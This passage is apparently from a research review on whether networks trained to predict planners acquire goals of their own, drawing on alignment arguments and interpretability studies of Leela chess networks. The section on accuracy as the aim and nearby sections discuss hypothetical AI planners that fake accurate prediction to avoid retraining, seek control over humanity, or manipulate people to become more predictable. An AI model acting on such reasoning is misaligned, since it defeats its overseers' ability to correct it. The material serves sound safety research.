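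Part of Cohen and Hutter's reply still holds, because the software carries out only the surrogate's output, which is a prediction of the target agent's action. For example, a surrogate of a fraud investigator may have to work out what the fraudster will do next, and so plan a theft internally. But it outputs only the investigator's move, which is to freeze the account, so no one carries out the fraudster's plan.

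This protection depends on which parts of the surrogate's output the software reads for commands. The investigator's surrogate might write out its reasoning first, including the transfer it expects the fraudster to order. If the software executes any text that looks like a transfer order, it will send the money.

Tool calls also bring the memory exception closer to ordinary use. When the target agent is a system administrator, its actions are computer commands, and the surrogate may be running them on a real computer. Planning which command to run is then both an imitation of human reasoning and a way of changing the world, though the goal is still the administrator's. For a surrogate with tools, we can therefore no longer rely on the plan not being carried out, and safety depends on whether the predicted agent is safe.

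Repeated tool calls can also keep a goal in place over a long task, because each action the surrogate takes goes into the log and counts as evidence about the agent. If the bookkeeper surrogate starts with no incriminating context and happens to disguise one payment, the probability that it is predicting an embezzler rises from 1% to about 90%, so it will probably disguise the next payment too. Over many runs, only about 1% would involve embezzlement, as in the data, but in those runs the harmful actions would fit together because, unlike independent random errors, they share a common cause in the inferred goal.

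The same habit leads to mistakes about facts in the world. Ortega and colleagues give the example of two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A surrogate that learned from the expert but isn't told where the prize is picks a box at random, treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, and predicts a prize with certainty, though the true probability is one half. To fix this, they treat the surrogate's own actions as interventions that carry no information about hidden causes. Applying this fix to goals would make the bookkeeper surrogate draw a new goal at every step, so its thefts would be scattered instead of coordinated.

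*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes another way in which simulated agents fall short. In its card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and a user asks it to predict the moves of a winner. It starts with a heart two times out of three, because random players who start with a diamond usually choose a heart later and lose, even though the model itself would have followed a first diamond with two more and won.

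Faithful simulators are therefore likely to plan worse than the agents they learned from, which gives some protection. That protection fades if developers retrain the simulator on its own actions. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to optimal play in the limit, and they note that common methods for turning language models into assistants involve something similar.

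### Acting on its own account

People who say that a surrogate "contains an optimizer" may mean that the planning is present, that a context can select it, or that the optimizer pursues goals of its own. The fraud investigator's surrogate shows that planning can be present without controlling the output. The bookkeeper surrogate shows that a context can select a harmful goal that the network doesn't otherwise pursue. When given a clean ledger, it returns to honest bookkeeping, and nothing inside it tries to get the incriminating ledger back. Andreas makes much the same point about his encyclopedia network, which could write as any of its authors without being one of them.

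To show that planning is present, researchers have to look inside the network or draw out abilities it doesn't normally display. To show that the context selects the goal, they can change the context and see whether the behaviour follows a different goal. A system with its own goal should keep it when the context points to a different one. One proposed test is to fill a prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. A predictor should continue the bad behaviour, because the examples suggest that it is predicting a bad agent, while an agent with its own good aims should stop. The test is less useful for detecting bad aims, since a deceptive agent could also continue the bad behaviour.

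The distinction is less clear when the surrogate has a memory. Suppose the bookkeeper surrogate can save notes between sessions. Real embezzlers keep track of which entries they have falsified, so a good simulation of one would too. The next session would begin with those notes in its context, which would lead the surrogate to simulate the embezzler again. The goal would then persist across sessions even though no part of the network holds it permanently. The firm losing money might find it hard to tell this surrogate from one with a goal of its own.

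Hubinger has become less worried that prediction alone will produce a system that pursues its own goals. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that training on a purely predictive loss should give "a predictor, not an agent", and that this has stayed true as models have grown. He puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. These are personal estimates, but they fit the view that a network can contain planning without having a goal of its own. He remains more worried about reinforcement learning on long tasks, for which his 2024 estimate was 20–25%.

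The two worries are connected because later training can use abilities that a model learned for prediction. Hubinger and colleagues expect models that predict people to acquire the machinery for long-term planning, even if they use it only for prediction. If developers then reward such a model for being helpful, it may at first predict what a very helpful agent would do. But earning the reward doesn't require a complete simulation of that agent, so training could keep the agent's planning and discard the rest. Hubinger and colleagues suggest mixing ordinary prediction into the later training so that the network still needs the whole simulation.

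## The case that the surrogate becomes an optimizer with its own aim

A surrogate might also predict a planner by doing its own planning, without reproducing the planner's thinking. In a 2016 online discussion, Jessica Taylor gave an argument for expecting this, which she credited to Nate Soares. Both then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

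A system could predict people's plans well by simulating them physically, but that would take far too much computation. It would take less computation to work out what a person wants, plan towards it with the system's own planning abilities, and predict that the person will do the same. Taylor pointed out that a surrogate could be very good at planning but mediocre at working out goals. It would predict well in training and then occasionally produce a competent plan for the wrong objective.

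For example, suppose a pharmacy chain trains a surrogate to predict the orders of its buyer, who wants patients to get their medicines, and the surrogate then places the orders it predicts. In every recorded week, keeping the shelves full served the buyer's aim, so the surrogate learned full shelves as her goal. Then a flu outbreak leaves a nearby hospital short of antivirals. The buyer would send the hospital half her stock, but the surrogate buys everything the wholesalers have left. Like the planning surrogate in the corridor, it has learned something that usually accompanied the goal instead of the goal itself, so better planning would leave the hospital with even less.

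Daniel Dewey objected in *All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies* that ordinary learned models might predict planners without any built-in planning. He thought a model much simpler than his full brain could approximately predict most of his behaviour. A system can learn to predict the weather without being given special weather faculties, and he saw no reason why planners should be different.

Taylor's answer depended on how long the person thinks. Shallow pattern recognition might predict what someone will say after a minute's thought. But a person who spends two weeks on a hard mathematical question breaks it into parts and keeps deciding which part to work on. A predictor of the final answer has to make similar decisions about its own computation, and it will need a huge amount of hardware if it makes them badly. A predictor that makes them well is planning at least as competently as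 the person, though possibly by quite different steps. Weather forecasting needs much less planning, perhaps only a choice of which clouds to simulate in detail.

Dewey and Taylor disagreed less than they first thought. Dewey claimed that nobody has to build the planning in, and Taylor agreed that training might produce it without anyone understanding how it works. That offers little reassurance about safety. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, told Dewey that if developers don't build such reasoning in explicitly, the model probably contains some anyway, and they will understand it even less.

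Taylor was not fully convinced by Soares's argument and thought a very accurate predictor would be safe. She worried about predictors that are only fairly accurate, which include every surrogate of a complicated agent built so far.

### Why the guess can be wrong

More data might seem to be the cure for a bad guess about someone's goal. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour is not enough. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R scores each action in each situation, and the planner p turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory. If π is the person's policy, meaning the action they take in every situation, then

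π = p(R).

An observer sees π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose the pharmacy buyer runs short of insulin every December. The natural explanation is that she wants to avoid shortages but forgets that the wholesalers close for Christmas. Two degenerate pairs fit her behaviour equally well:

- R is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores R and outputs π. On this account, the buyer has no preferences and simply does what she does.
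- R gives −1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to every alternative, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest score. On this account, she hates everything she does and reliably chooses it anyway.

Both explanations are absurd, but preferring simple explanations doesn't easily rule them out. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Adding one instruction to the shortest program for the true pair applies the planner to the reward function, which gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into either degenerate pair. A degenerate pair is therefore at most a few instructions more complex than the true one.

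There is no such guarantee in the other direction. The true pair records which of the buyer's actions are mistakes, and π doesn't contain that information, so Mindermann and Armstrong expect the true pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones. They also show that reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged. An explanation on which the buyer wants the exact opposite of what she really wants is therefore about as simple as the truth. (The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair had the shortest program, but it would be a contrived one.)

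A wrong planner-reward pair is not always a problem for a surrogate, since every pair that fits the whole of π predicts the buyer perfectly, including the one on which she hates everything she does. It becomes a problem when the records cover only some situations, because pairs that agree on those can disagree elsewhere. It also becomes a problem if the planner improves while the reward stays the same. For example, if further training replaced the perverse planner in the second pair with a competent one, the surrogate would start avoiding everything the buyer used to do.

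Soares's predictor is exposed to this problem from the start because it uses its own planner. If that planner always accounts for holidays, the predictor can't attribute the December shortages to forgetfulness and has to explain them through the reward, perhaps by inferring that the buyer wants little insulin in stock in December. This predicts her orders correctly year after year. But if a wholesaler accidentally delivers extra insulin one December, the surrogate sends it back, even though the buyer would be relieved to have it.

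Mindermann and Armstrong describe a similar weakness in existing methods for inferring preferences. Many of these methods assume that people usually choose well and make random slips, so they infer the wrong preferences when people repeat the same kind of mistake. The researchers conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions about people that observation can't supply.

The theorem doesn't show that a neural network would learn a bad pair. Program length alone doesn't determine which explanation a network learns, and a surrogate may have much more data than a list of orders. If that data included the buyer's emails complaining about the shortages, the surrogate would predict those emails poorly unless it also attributed to her a wish to complain. Even so, a surrogate that explains every mistake as a preference could fit a lot of data before anyone noticed.

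### Losing the limits on human planning

A surrogate could learn the right goal and still go wrong by pursuing it too far. In his 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger argues that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning. The model probably won't learn that process exactly, so it might learn a planning process with dangerous subgoals. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, or has an upper limit on their satisfaction, and the imitator learns the planning without the limit.

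Suppose the pharmacy buyer looks four weeks ahead. A supplier offers a discount worth $10 a week in return for a fee of $100. Over four weeks she would save $40 and pay $100, so she declines. A planner that looked a year ahead would expect to save $520 and accept. If every offer in the records either paid for itself within four weeks or never did, the records can't show which planner made the decisions. Similarly, if the shelves have room for only 500 boxes, "keep 500 boxes in stock" and "keep as many boxes in stock as possible" lead to the same orders until the chain rents a bigger warehouse. A planner with no time limit and no upper limit on its goal has reasons to acquire money and influence that the buyer never had.

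In a later discussion, Krueger said the worry was specifically about superhuman planning, because it is probably simpler to specify than human planning. For example, "find the best plan" is a shorter instruction than "find the plan that this buyer would think of when busy".

Cohen and Hutter reply, as they do to the rational-subroutine argument, that people don't plan optimally. The data would show this, and a predictor has to fit all of the data. A model could treat people as optimal planners in a few special contexts and as ordinary humans everywhere else, but that would be a needlessly complicated account of the data. Developers couldn't easily create the problem by collecting only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognise them. Cohen and Hutter also consider whether training might produce a model of optimal planning because it is only a small change away from human planning.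 They answer that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so if a small change would improve the fit, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it.

A calculation shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose the superhuman planner is 100 bits simpler than the human one, which gives it a head start of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Suppose also that the two differ on 100 recorded decisions, and that for each one the human planner gives the actual choice a probability of 0.5 and the superhuman planner gives it 0.1. Together, those decisions favour the human planner by a factor of 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, which far outweighs the head start.

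However, how well the data protect against a planner depends on how many of its decisions differ from the human's. A planner that openly tried to take over the world would differ from a pharmacy buyer almost all the time. One that looked a year ahead might never differ from her in the records, in which case they could not rule it out. The data therefore protect best against the most extreme planners, unless those planners have a reason to act like humans during training. Smaller errors may survive, but many would do little harm. Krueger also writes in the post that an approximate imitation may be good enough.

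Krueger called the argument from data very good but doubted that deep networks learn by weighing every hypothesis against the evidence. Networks often seem to learn a general idea first and its exceptions later. A network might learn to plan before it learned how people limit their planning, which would leave a dangerous period between "I'm doing planning" and "I'm planning like a human, warts and all".

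During ordinary imitation learning, a model in this interval would have few ways to do damage. It only assigns probabilities to actions that people have already taken, and training would penalize its unlimited planning each time that planning led to a bad prediction. The interval would matter more if developers deployed a half-trained model, or if the planner could protect itself from further training by predicting accurately on purpose while waiting for a chance to pursue its own goal.

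Cohen and Hutter think this self-protection would probably fail. The network would need one part to predict what a human would do and another, a planner with its own goal, to decide whether to output that prediction. To avoid being changed, the planner would have to approve the prediction every time. But a planner that always approves adds nothing to accuracy, and the network would predict better if that part were reused for something useful, such as spotting exceptions. Training can adjust the weights in a huge number of directions, and the planner has almost no control over those adjustments if it can only approve or not approve. Its ability to pursue its own goal should therefore decay. Cohen and Hutter don't regard this argument as conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. For example, if the same weights both predict people and pursue the hidden goal, the two functions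 are harder to separate.

### Accuracy as the aim

The surrogate's planner might pursue accurate prediction instead of the distorted version of the target agent's goal discussed so far. Developers train the surrogate to predict accurately, but a planner could pursue accuracy in ways they would strongly object to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2008, and Cohen and Hutter call it the attention-director argument. Very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about. To predict the pharmacy buyer's next order, a surrogate may have to decide whether to focus on the flu season or on her budget. Something inside the surrogate makes these decisions, aiming to predict accurately. Like the planner in the rational-subroutine argument, this attention-director then infers that control over humanity would help it do so, and tries to take control.

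Cohen and Hutter first point out that predicting someone's next action is a very short-term goal, which leaves little time to take over the world. Their main reply concerns the model that the attention-director needs in order to compare the effects of its choices. In the simplest model, a choice affects a calculation, the calculation produces a prediction, and nothing afterwards matters. In a more complicated model, the same choice changes the state of a physical computer, which can affect the world around it. Only the second model would give the attention-director a reason to seek power. But both fit everything it has experienced, because engineers design computers so that a calculation has no outside effects while it is still running. The attention-director should therefore learn the simpler model.

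Cohen and Hutter argue that the second model is more complex even if a surrogate of humans must already know a great deal about Earth, including its computers. That knowledge covers, at most, what happens after the choice the attention-director actually makes. To compare options, the attention-director must also work out what would happen after choices it doesn't make, which requires rules for inserting each imaginary choice into its picture of a particular computer. The simpler model doesn't need those rules. Real computers can leak information, for example through unintended physical effects of a calculation. But an attention-director that doesn't know this has no reason to look for a leak, and the first one is unlikely to happen by accident.

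Their reply is convincing for a model trained on a fixed set of records. It is less convincing when developers release a surrogate and then retrain it on later records, because its earlier predictions may have influenced those records. For example, a widely published forecast that a bank will fail can help make it fail. A surrogate that learned about such effects might try to make people easier to predict.

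Ordinary training still doesn't reward it for doing so. Suppose a slightly false forecast raises today's loss by 0.1 nats and makes tomorrow's events easier to predict by 1 nat. Training compares today's forecast with today's events, so it penalises the false forecast. Tomorrow's events are easier for every version of the network to predict, including versions that would have forecast accurately today, so the manipulation gives the version that made it no advantage over the others. If developers used reinforcement learning to reward accuracy over a whole year, the manipulation would gain 0.9 nats overall, and training could strengthen it.

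Critics of this reassurance say that a planner might understand all of this and behave well until it had enough power. Defenders reply that training improves networks gradually, so before it produced a planner that could hide perfectly, it would produce clumsy ones that sometimes misjudged when to act and lost accuracy. They also note that a perfect training score is compatible with many hidden behaviours besides planning, such as crashing after release, so something else would have to explain why training picked the planner.

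### An optimizer inside a predictor

Researchers have found an optimizer in small networks that only predict. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences in which a hidden rule turned each item into the next. The rule differed between sequences, so a network had to infer it from the items it had already seen. The researchers found that the networks' layers were carrying out a form of gradient descent, the same general method developers use to train networks.

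A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose the sequence so far is 8, 4, 2, and the hidden rule is to multiply by some number w. The squared error of a guess about w is

½[(4 − 8w)² + (2 − 4w)²].

At w = 0, the slope of this function is −(4 × 8 + 2 × 4) = −40. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a step of size 1/80 moves w to 40/80 = 0.5, the correct value. The predicted next number is then 0.5 × 2 = 1. A simple version of attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input, can do the same calculation. It multiplies each earlier number by the current one, uses the result to weight the number that followed, adds up the weighted numbers, and divides by 80: (8 × 2 × 4 + 4 × 2 × 2)/80 = 1.

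The network was therefore fitting a small model each time it made a prediction. This makes it a reasonable candidate for a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it searches for settings that reduce an internal measure of error. But its objective is only to reduce the squared error on numbers already in the input. It can choose only the settings of a simple formula, and the search ends once the prediction is made. It has no representation of how its predictions affect the world. The sequences came from equations, so there was no target agent whose goal the network could get wrong. It resembles the harmless attention-director that Cohen and Hutter describe, whose choices concern only the calculation in progress.

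Later work casts doubt on whether large language models do the same thing. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared the effects of putting examples in the prompt of the open model LLaMA-7B with the effects of training it on those examples by gradient descent. The two methods changed the model's outputs in different ways, and they also differed in how much the order of the examples mattered. Language models do learn from examples in a prompt, but these results suggest that they may not do it by the method found in the small networks.

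### Optimizing in order to imitate

Christiano distinguishes two ways a model may optimize, which helps to separate a planning surrogate from a faithful simulator. It may optimize in order to imitate, running its own search to work out what a person would say. Or it may optimize as a result of imitating, because it copies the steps people use to solve problems and those steps work for the model too. He expects real models to do some of both.

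Suppose a language model has to predict how much a city's new tram line will cost. If it optimizes in order to imitate, it might first make its best estimate by its own methods, which may look nothing like human thought, and then adjust the figure to match what the human writer would have said. If it optimizes by virtue of imitating, it writes out the comparisons with other tram lines that a human analyst would make, and its estimate is good because those comparisons are informative. Much of its best thinking then happens in steps that people can read.

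Christiano suggests testing a model by having it predict the outcome of a news story directly, then having it predict a person thinking step by step about the same outcome. If the imitated person does better, a significant part of the model's ability must depend on imitating human thinking. He expected mixed results. A model has absorbed a lot of unstated knowledge about how news stories turn out, which helps with the direct forecast, but he thought copying human steps was the better way to use models for most economically valuable work.

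Writing out the steps also gives the model more computation, which could itself improve its answers. A fairer test would add a third condition in which the model writes the same amount of irrelevant text before answering. If this text helped as much as the reasoning, the content of the human steps would not explain the improvement. The test also works best on models that have only been pretrained. Reinforcement learning can teach a model reasoning steps that get good results but don't resemble anything a person would write, so success with step-by-step reasoning would no longer show that the model was imitating people.

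Christiano thought that the language models of the time optimized mostly by imitating people. It was much easier to get a model to solve a problem by having it imitate a person solving it than by setting up a task where it had to solve the problem to predict a person's behaviour. He agreed that a model close to perfect prediction would have to be intelligent in order to predict, and would gain almost nothing from copying human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before any model came close to perfect prediction. He was unsure whether models would shift from imitating problem-solving to solving problems in order to predict before or after they became superhuman. He thought 50% was a reasonable starting point without further argument, and he counted each stronger model that still worked mainly by imitating as weak evidence that the shift would come later.

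Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, replied with an argument about when the shift should happen. A human brain takes a very long description, so a learner that favours simple explanations is unlikely to include one. But brains are the way they are for reasons, such as the pressures under which they evolved, and a good enough reasoner could infer some of their features instead of storing them. Modelling the whole world in enough detail to derive a brain would take too much computation. Kosoy argued that an explanation of human behaviour that needs less computation would be an agent that reasons about the world more cleverly than the training algorithm and uses that reasoning to predict people. In her theory, this level of reasoning can't be fully separated from having goals. She therefore expected the shift to come before AI succeeded at any task that needs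 reasoning as sophisticated as inferring the properties of human brains from their wider context. She could not turn this into a concrete milestone, but she thought the language models of the time had probably not reached it.

Another participant doubted that simplicity was the right measure. Gradient descent is simple to describe but takes a long time to run, whereas a trained network has billions of weights but limited computation for each prediction. The network therefore has room for a complicated description of people but little time for an internal agent to work everything out afresh. On this view, the shift would come later than Kosoy expected. A third participant replied that training doesn't directly reward speed. As long as an algorithm fits within the network's layers, the usual penalties favour one that depends on fewer weights, so simplicity is again the relevant measure.

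## What networks trained to copy planners compute

Arguments about simplicity and speed don't settle whether a surrogate of a planner will search or follow rules. Researchers can check this if they know how the target agent plans and can inspect the network that copies it. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, meets both conditions.

Leela combines a neural network with a tree search. The search starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated yet. It then passes the evaluation back up the line and starts again. At each step it takes the move a with the highest value of

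Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of earlier visits to move a, P(a) is the probability the network gave the move before any visits, N(a) is the number of visits to it, and N is the total for all moves. The weight c controls how much P(a) counts. The search therefore returns to moves that have worked out well and also tries plausible moves with few visits. In a real game, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

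The network's policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, learns from these counts. If the search makes 800 visits, with 600 to a knight sacrifice, 150 to a rook move and 50 to a pawn move, the target probabilities are 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), training minimises the cross-entropy between these shares and the network's output. This is the prediction loss from the first section, with the search as the target agent. The entropy floor is also known, and is about 0.70 nats for this position.

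The surrogate can't copy the search step by step, because a search with 400 visits runs a network up to 400 times, whereas the surrogate runs only once, through 15 layers. It must instead use rules, a kind of planning that takes much less computation, or a mixture of the two. The target agent isn't a pure planner. Its search relies on a network's initial estimates, so the surrogate may also learn rules of thumb that the search never corrected.

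### Look-ahead in a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela policy network that had learned from an earlier model's search records but was run without search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about each one.

The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves but a smaller, weaker version doesn't, because simple rules are less likely to be enough to solve these. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both sides' turns. A network that is looking ahead should be using information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

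The first method, activation patching, tests this by copying activations from one run of the network into another. Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle slightly so that its solution no longer worked, ran the network on both versions, and copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original run. Copying the third move's destination square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the destinations of the first and third moves and the altered square, copying the most influential remaining square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

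The second method removes connections. One attention head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. In a related experiment, the researchers blocked information about what the piece could do after its third move, such as which squares a rook on h4 would attack. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

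The third method was to train a probe, a small classifier that reads information out of a network's activations. The probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so this result needs support from the other two methods.

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the surrogate looks ahead in difficult positions. They don't show that it is a mesa-optimizer, because Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares different lines.

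In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for signs that a network compares alternative lines of play. Cruz used 609 positions where the network was split almost evenly between two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, as expected if it were weighing the two lines. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

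The mechanism looks less uniform than a general planning procedure. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to. It matters much less in other patterns, and other heads matter more when no checkmate is near. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The boundary may not be sharp, because a network could learn a few hundred patterns of the form "if they take there, I can go here" and chain them together.

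### Solutions found and then dropped

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to ask whether the network plays the moves that its look-ahead finds. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running set of activations. To see what the network would play after layer k, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the activations through the policy head. This gives a full set of move probabilities at every depth.

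These intermediate readouts are playable chess policies. In a tournament, the readout from the input alone was rated 351 Elo. The rating rose to 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after the second-to-last layer, and the full network reached 2,268. The ranking of moves also changes a great deal across layers. In one puzzle where a knight sacrifice wins, layers 9 and 10 favoured a queen check that loses the queen, layer 12 favoured a rook move, and the final output gave the sacrifice a probability of 87.5%.

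In other puzzles, the network favors the right move partway through its computation but ends up choosing another. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Similar criteria produced 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so such puzzles are common among hard positions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only puzzles in which the network gave each later winning move a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead.

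To test whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on them. All three methods gave the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also examined the forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the solution first. Cutting the single attention weight between the two squares removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, so look-ahead was helping to produce answers that the final layer discarded.

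Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used hand-written scores from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish for things like king safety and threats. If π(m) is the probability a layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes score c, then the layer's preference for c is

Σ π(m) · Δc(m), summed over the legal moves.

For example, suppose a quiet move makes the king safer by 20 points and a sacrifice makes it less safe by 50. A layer that gives these moves probabilities of 70% and 30% has a preference of 14 − 15 = −1, while one that gives them 90% and 10% has a preference of 18 − 5 = 13. On real positions, early and middle layers favored attacking moves, and later layers put more weight on safety.

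To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to calculate which change in the activations would make the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations in the opposite direction at the second-to-last layer, and the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

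This is good evidence that a bias towards safety contributes to the failures, but it doesn't mean that the bias alone suppressed 71.7% of the solutions. In the general set, the push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which the readout had found no solution at any layer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making the network play more boldly on a test full of sacrifices, rather than from recovering solutions that the final layer had discarded.

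When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. So the surrogate fails in these positions because it predicts its target agent badly, not because the target is wrong. Such positions probably never came up in training, and even if they had, the pressure to fix the error might have been weak. In one of the forgotten puzzles, the network gives the solution a probability of 5.8%. If the search gave it 93% of visits, that move would contribute −0.93 × ln 0.058, or about 2.65 nats, to the loss. But if such positions made up one in 10,000 of the training data, they would add less than 0.0003 nats to the average loss. A rule that favours safety could easily reduce the loss by more than that in other positions.

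The network also has a value head, which estimates the chances of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the network's chosen move. To get these ratings, the researchers had to make each move on the board and run the network again. One step of search outside the network would therefore correct nearly all of these choices. Within a single run, the network has a winning line of play and the means to recognise a winning position, but it doesn't reliably use those means to choose the winning line.

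The forgotten puzzles, in which the network drops a solution it had ranked first, are hard to reconcile with a unified mesa-optimizer that aims to win. They don't fit well with a rival planner that seeks safety for its own sake either. In 63.4% of them, the solution still ranked first after the final attention step, with only a feed-forward step remaining. That step processes each square separately, so it can't trace a new line of play across the board. It can reweight moves using information that earlier layers gathered, which looks more like habit than planning.

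Leela's network uses both search and heuristics. It looks ahead and uses what it finds, but learned rules can still overrule the result. Finding a planning mechanism in a surrogate therefore doesn't prove that it will act on its plans, and a surrogate whose output is harmless may still have found a harmful plan. When Leela runs with its usual external search, enough visits recover the overruled solutions, although the final layer's preferences make this take longer.

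A newer Leela network shows a similar weakness. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into thousands of simpler features and traced which ones supported each candidate move. The 100 most influential features for each of the top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network's confidence was high. This suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves in parallel, through largely separate pathways.

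In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White can checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the queen move to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues traced the queen move's low initial percentage to features that overvalued defence. A search only one move deep would have found the checkmate with or without the g2 pawn.

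Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), who went on to fine-tune the same network by self-play, found in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that it ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

### Playing strength as evidence

A surrogate's playing strength is much weaker evidence of what it computes. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on the output of Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these evaluations. It plays by evaluating every legal move and choosing the one it rates highest, without exploring any replies.

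This network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with a 400-step search and 99.8% for Stockfish itself. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the network's training data, so it can't have done this by memorising them.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and may avoid losing. Few people play against programs, so ratings from the two pools may not be comparable. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, because online ratings run well above those from games played in person and nobody has tested the networks at slow time controls.

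Elo ratings are safer to compare within a single pool of players. In the researchers' own tournament, the network was rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish it learned from was rated 2711. That 412-point gap gives the network an expected score of about 9% against Stockfish. The surrogate had therefore learned a lot from the planner but was still much weaker.

A surrogate can value the right outcome without following a plan to reach it, as the chess network trained by Ruoss and colleagues shows. Stockfish reports the number of moves to a forced checkmate, but the researchers recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning. The network therefore scored a checkmate in three moves the same as one in five. It could start one winning sequence, switch to another on the next move, and sometimes end up with a draw. The researchers had to use Stockfish to choose among the network's top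 five moves when the network rated all five as certain to win.

That error came from the labels, so it doesn't show that the network can't look ahead. "Without search" means that the program around the network doesn't search. Jenner and colleagues note that Ruoss's network is similar to Leela's in architecture and strength and may also have learned to look ahead. Among smaller versions with equal numbers of parameters, a 16-layer network solved 81.3% of the puzzles and a four-layer one solved 40.5%. More layers allow more step-by-step computation, but also more elaborate rules.

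### When the record gives away the plan

A surrogate of a planner can also learn a shortcut that involves no planning, even when the planning problem is easy. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with a path-finding task. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. A model receives a scrambled list of the connections, the starting point and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route. An easy method is to trace the path backwards from the goal and then reverse it.

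Suppose five roads leave a city, each passing through three towns and ending at a fourth. The only decision is which road to take. During ordinary next-token training, the model's input includes the correct route so far each time it predicts the next town. Once the input includes the first town, the model can find the second by looking up the connection that starts there. It can find the remaining towns the same way, without using the destination.

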